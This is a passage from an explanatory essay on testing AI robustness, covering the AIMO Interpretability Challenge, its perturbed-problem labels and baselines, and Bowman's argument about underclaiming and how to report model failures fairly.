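A competition that began in July 2026 tests such predictions on much harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them previously unpublished. Each entry receives one of these problems and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model would also solve changed versions. The models come mainly from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for systems that solve olympiad-level problems.

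To produce the changed versions, mathematicians write each solution as a short program, much like a GSM-Symbolic template. The organisers can then rename things, add irrelevant information or typos, or remove a premise so that the problem has no solution. They label a model brittle on a problem if it fails most of the variants and robust otherwise, so a model that solves 6 of 10 variants is robust. The organisers leave out unclear cases, which makes the labels more reliable but the task easier than judging models in practice.

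The labels also depend on the programs being right. One published template asks for m + n, where m/n is a length in a triangle, in lowest terms. It states only that CA is longer than BC, and that BC is more than twice as long as AB. The sides BC = 100, CA = 110 and AB = 30 meet these conditions, and the template's formula gives a length of 48,000/3,263, so the answer should be 51,263. But the program considers only denominators below 1,000, so it returns a different number and would mark a correct answer wrong. The organisers may filter out such cases later, but the example shows why someone should check the variants as well as the original problem.

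Štefánik and colleagues tested two baselines on a sample of the data with one model of 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Probe on the last input token | up to 58.4% (± 7.5) |
| Confidence signals during the written reasoning | up to 69.2% (± 10.1) |

The probe's lead over guessing is barely larger than its margin of error. Each figure is also the best result from several classifiers, so both may overstate performance a little. If these results hold up, methods that examine internal representations will have to beat a fairly simple measure of confidence.

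An entry might also do well by learning to recognise each model and guessing from how often that model fails, since the public validation data cover every type of model in the private test. The organisers plan to report accuracy for each model separately, which should reveal this shortcut.

The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists an entry deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December. The organisers had not published results as of early October.

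They have published examples of variants that lowered models' accuracy. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% when they rephrased the triangle problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60% to 30% on another problem when they added typing errors. But they chose these examples to show that the variants can mislead models. The percentages are also round, so they probably tested each version about ten times, and a fall from six right answers to three could easily be due to chance.

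### When a report of failure misleads

People can easily turn examples like these into claims about what AI can't do. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers wary of hype often describe models as less capable than they are. He thinks this is dangerous because users who can see that a system works will stop trusting researchers who call it useless, even when those researchers warn about real harms. Underclaiming also leaves people less prepared for more capable systems.

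Some of these claims rest on outdated models. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that a misleading sentence added to a passage could fool systems that answered questions about it. Researchers went on citing the result as evidence about current systems, although newer ones did much better. Bowman gives these F1 scores:

| System | Year | Original passages | Stronger attack | Weaker attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
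| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years, errors on the attacked passages fell by about half. By 2020, the 2017 scores were therefore a poor measure of the size of the problem. But the stronger attack still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, so the 2017 paper remained a good guide to what to test.

Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96%. Much of the research on counting also studies outdated models.

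His other main criticism is of tests made up of examples that a particular model gets wrong. Suppose an improved film-review model gets 95% of 2,000 negated reviews right. A tester who keeps only the 100 errors has a test on which it scores 0%, and might conclude that the model ignores negation. Bowman found a paper that used a test built around models' errors to conclude that language models don't take negation into account.

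The same procedure could make a careful person look incompetent. People often disagree about the right answer to questions about language, and a test made only of the questions on which one person disagreed with the majority would give that person 0% too. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* adds that many such examples can overemphasise rare events, and that the people who write them may focus on a few weaknesses of one model.

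A test built to defeat a model can still expose how it fails, and Bowman accepts that such tests help researchers understand a model's limits. But the tester has to compare the model's errors with its right answers. Suppose "not" is more than five words away from the word it reverses in 80 of the 100 reviews the model got wrong, but in only 380 of the 1,900 it got right. The model therefore fails on 80 of the 460 reviews with a distant "not" (17%) and on 20 of the 1,540 others (1.3%). This difference gives the tester a reason to suspect that distance is a cause, which the 100 errors alone couldn't have provided.

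The tester can then write new reviews with "not" at various distances and keep all of them, whatever the model answers. Those reviews give a fair estimate of how often the model fails. Running them on other models shows whether they share the weakness. A set made up only of one model's errors can't show this fairly, because models similar to that one will also do badly on it.

### What a report of a failure should state

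Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. Comparisons with people need a human score as well, and reports based on an explanation should say whether anyone tested the proposed cause. For the first film-review model, a report could look like this:

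| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | The exact version, tested in October 2026, with a current leading model tested alongside it |
| Scores on the same items | Model 34.5%, people 93%, on 400 negated reviews, with each person answering alone |
| How the tester chose the items | Wrote them to a fixed rule before running the model, and removed none because of its answers |
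| Whether the tester tested the cause | Deleted "not" from all 400 reviews, and the answer stayed the same in 70% of them |

The human score has to come from the same items as the model's, because people might also do worse on negated reviews than their overall score of 97%. In the example, people got 91% on "not a dull film", so part of the model's error there may come from reviews that are unclear to people too.

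A tester who hasn't tested the cause should report only that the model fails on negated reviews. "The model ignores negation" is a claim about what happens inside the model. The same scores could have another cause, such as too few clearly labeled negated reviews in the training data, and that would need a different repair.

The tester should also make the test easy to repeat on later models. Bowman points out that developers are likely to deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next and to avoid carrying over failures. A failure found in one model may be gone in its successor. Publishing the test items makes the test easy to repeat, but developers may then train on them, deliberately or not. A template partly avoids this problem, because the tester can publish the rule and fill in new examples each time.
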